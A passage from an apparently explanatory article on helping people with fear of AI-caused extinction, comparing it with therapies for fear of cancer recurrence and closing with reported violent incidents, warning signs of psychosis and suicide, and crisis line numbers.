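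It would be just as bad for a therapist to agree that everyone will die. Hearing this from an authority would frighten the person more, even though a therapist's opinion on AI is worth no more than anyone else's.

A better approach is to question what the client concludes from the forecast and leave the forecast itself alone. A therapist can't check a client's estimate that there's a 40% chance AI kills us by 2040. But if the client thinks "So I was a bad mother to have him", the therapist can ask whether she would judge another mother that way. The therapist can also question thoughts like "nothing I do matters" and "I have to read all of this tonight". These conclusions don't follow from the estimate, and they often cause much of the suffering.

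In Blashki's experience, anxiety about health, the environment or technology usually eases once the worry becomes specific and the patient can act on it. He suggests naming the worry, reading fewer sensational headlines and asking who is accountable when AI goes wrong. This is sensible advice for somebody worried about deepfakes, but it would have helped the content writer less, because she could do hardly anything about the danger she feared and needed to learn to live with it.

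### What therapists do for people who have had cancer

Many people who have finished cancer treatment live with a fear that may be realistic. The disease could come back, and doctors can't honestly promise that it won't. *Protocol of a randomized controlled trial of the fear of recurrence therapy* reports that fear of recurrence reaches a clinically significant level in up to 49% of survivors, and links it to distress, lower quality of life and more use of medical services.

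A therapy called ConquerFear was designed for them. Butow, Bell and colleagues (2013) set out a randomised trial of it in *Conquer fear*, and *Study protocol for the evaluation of Fear-Less* describes what happens in the five sessions. Each session lasts about an hour, and they take place one or two weeks apart with a psychologist, in person or online.

The psychologist first assesses the patient's fear and explains a theory of what keeps it going. They discuss how cancer has changed her view of life, and at home she works out what she values and sets goals based on those values. Next they discuss how earlier events, such as a trauma, may affect what the fear means to her. She also starts daily attention training. In this exercise, people usually listen to several sounds and practise moving their attention from one to another, so that they can later move it away from a frightening thought.

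After that she learns "detached mindfulness", which means noticing a thought without judging it or reacting to it. When she thinks "it's back", she lets the thought be there and carries on with what she was doing, without arguing with it, pushing it away or feeling for lumps. The psychologist later gives her information about possible symptoms of a recurrence, so that she has a better idea of what to report to a doctor.

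Most of this therapy would work the same way whether her chance of recurrence was 5% or 50%, because it aims to reduce how much of her day the fear takes up. That makes it a promising model for treating people whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe a therapist can't dispute.

Other therapies for the same fear use different methods, and some of their trials can give stronger evidence than others. The Canadian trial whose protocol gives the 49% figure tests a group therapy that combines cognitive and existential approaches. The plan was to divide 144 women who had had breast or gynaecological cancer into sixteen groups, some for the therapy and others for ordinary support. Both kinds of group meet for two hours a week for six weeks, so if the therapy groups do better, having company and someone to listen can't be the only reason.

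A Dutch trial was designed with a weaker comparison. Van de Wal, Gielissen and colleagues (2015), in *Study protocol of the SWORD-study*, planned to give some of 104 very fearful cancer survivors cognitive behavioural therapy, partly online, and to compare them with survivors receiving their usual care. If the therapy group improved more, the cause could be the therapy's techniques or just the regular attention. The result would still help a hospital decide whether to offer the therapy, because it would show that offering it was better than not offering it.

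*Effect of Psychological Intervention on Fear of Cancer Recurrence* (Tauber, O'Toole and colleagues, 2019) combined trials of psychological treatments for that fear. These treatments tend to reduce the fear somewhat without getting rid of it. A person with a doom belief can probably expect no more than that from therapy, and perhaps less, since nobody seems to have run a trial on fear of AI extinction.

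Edgington and Nelson recommend acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches patients to accept difficult thoughts and still act on their values, for teenagers troubled by AI. They base this on theory and the therapy's purpose, not on a trial with teenagers who fear AI. Therapists also use it for fear of recurrence. *Adapting an in-person acceptance and commitment therapy–based psychological intervention* (Sinclair, Gillanders and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a version that Scottish services moved online during the pandemic. Online therapy could suit people like Ivanov's client Chang, who lives far from anybody who shares his worries.

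Climate anxiety is more like fear of AI than fear about cancer is, because it also concerns everyone's future and people disagree about how bad things will get. But few trials have tested treatments for climate anxiety so far, so research on treating fear about cancer is the better guide for now.

### How far does the comparison with cancer go?

A person worried about AI has only experts' guesses to go on, and a therapist can't refer them to someone who knows the right probability of catastrophe. A cancer patient, by contrast, can get a forecast based on what happened to thousands of people with the same tumour. That forecast may be wrong for her, but it usually improves with each year that she stays well.

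The information about symptoms would need the most rewriting. A cancer survivor can learn which pains to report and then ignore the others. There is no agreed list of warning signs for an AI catastrophe, so a frightened person can see every new model as one. A therapist and client could agree on their own rule, such as reading AI news once a week and deciding in advance what kind of event would justify changing a plan. The rule would help limit checking, but the chosen events would not necessarily be the right warning signs.

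Cancer patients also get recognition from other people, such as meals from friends and time off from employers. People who fear AI may be ridiculed instead, as the content writer was, or told that the danger is a marketing stunt. Their therapist may therefore need to spend more time on loneliness than one treating fear of cancer recurrence would, and a group might help more than the same exercises done alone.

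A mother who fears extinction can't take comfort in what she will leave behind, the way a mother with cancer can by writing letters to her children or saving money for them. Therapy based on what a patient values can still help her, because reading to her son tonight is valuable whatever happens later.

Advice to notice a thought about AI and let it pass is awkward for people who work on AI safety, because their job is to think about AI. It makes more sense as a skill for evenings and weekends. Many people in Spencer Greenberg's survey had trouble putting work out of their minds, and the cancer therapies may help most with this.

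Therapists who treat fear of extinction are also in an unusual position, because they would die in the same catastrophe as their patients, whereas a psychologist treating a cancer survivor doesn't normally have cancer. Some therapists may dismiss the fear because they don't want to think about it themselves, and others may become afraid too.

A therapist's experience with serious illness may matter more than knowledge of AI. A therapist who has worked with cancer patients for ten years already knows how to help someone whose fear might come true, and can quickly learn terms such as p(doom). If the client has depression or an anxiety disorder, a doctor may also suggest an antidepressant. These drugs often take several weeks to work, and their effect doesn't depend on whether the client is right about AI.

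### Emergencies and violence

A few people with strong fears about AI have been involved in serious crises. In late 2025, a 27-year-old co-founder of Stop AI, a protest group committed to non-violence, went missing. About two weeks later, San Francisco police feared he might target OpenAI employees, and his friends feared for his safety, according to Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed*. There seems to be no later public report of what happened to him.

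On 10 April 2026 somebody set fire to a gate at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. No one was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. Federal prosecutors allege that he had travelled there to kill Altman and was carrying a document that called for crimes against AI executives, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the document discussed "our impending extinction". California prosecutors charged him with attempted murder.

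He has pleaded not guilty and is presumed innocent. At a hearing in July, the court heard that he had a mental health diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment in place of prosecution, though his lawyers were not seeking it then. His lawyer said he had been acutely psychotic at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). An FBI official had earlier called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious". A person can plan while psychotic, so both descriptions could be accurate, and it is for the court to decide what happened and why.

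*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes the questions campaign groups faced after the attack. PauseAI condemned the violence and said the accused had no role in the group. It said the accused had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence. Altman himself wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

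These cases can't show that doom beliefs make people violent. If The Argument's poll is roughly right, tens of millions of American voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction, and hardly any of them have attacked anybody. The cases also don't show that the belief is harmless in someone already losing touch with reality. Friends who share the belief may be slower than others to notice that something is wrong, because much of what the person says sounds normal to them. Warning signs include hardly sleeping for days, hearing voices, claiming a special mission, and saying that particular people deserve to be hurt. Someone with these signs needs a same-day medical assessment, and a threat against a particular person is a reason to call the police.

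Suicidal thoughts can be easy to miss in someone who expects a catastrophe. "We'll all be dead in five years anyway" may be a forecast, or it may mean that the speaker sees no reason to put off dying. The way to find out is to ask directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves, and asking doesn't put the idea into anyone's head. Someone in immediate danger needs the emergency services. In the United States people can call or text the 988 crisis line at any hour, and in Britain and Ireland they can call Samaritans on 116 123.
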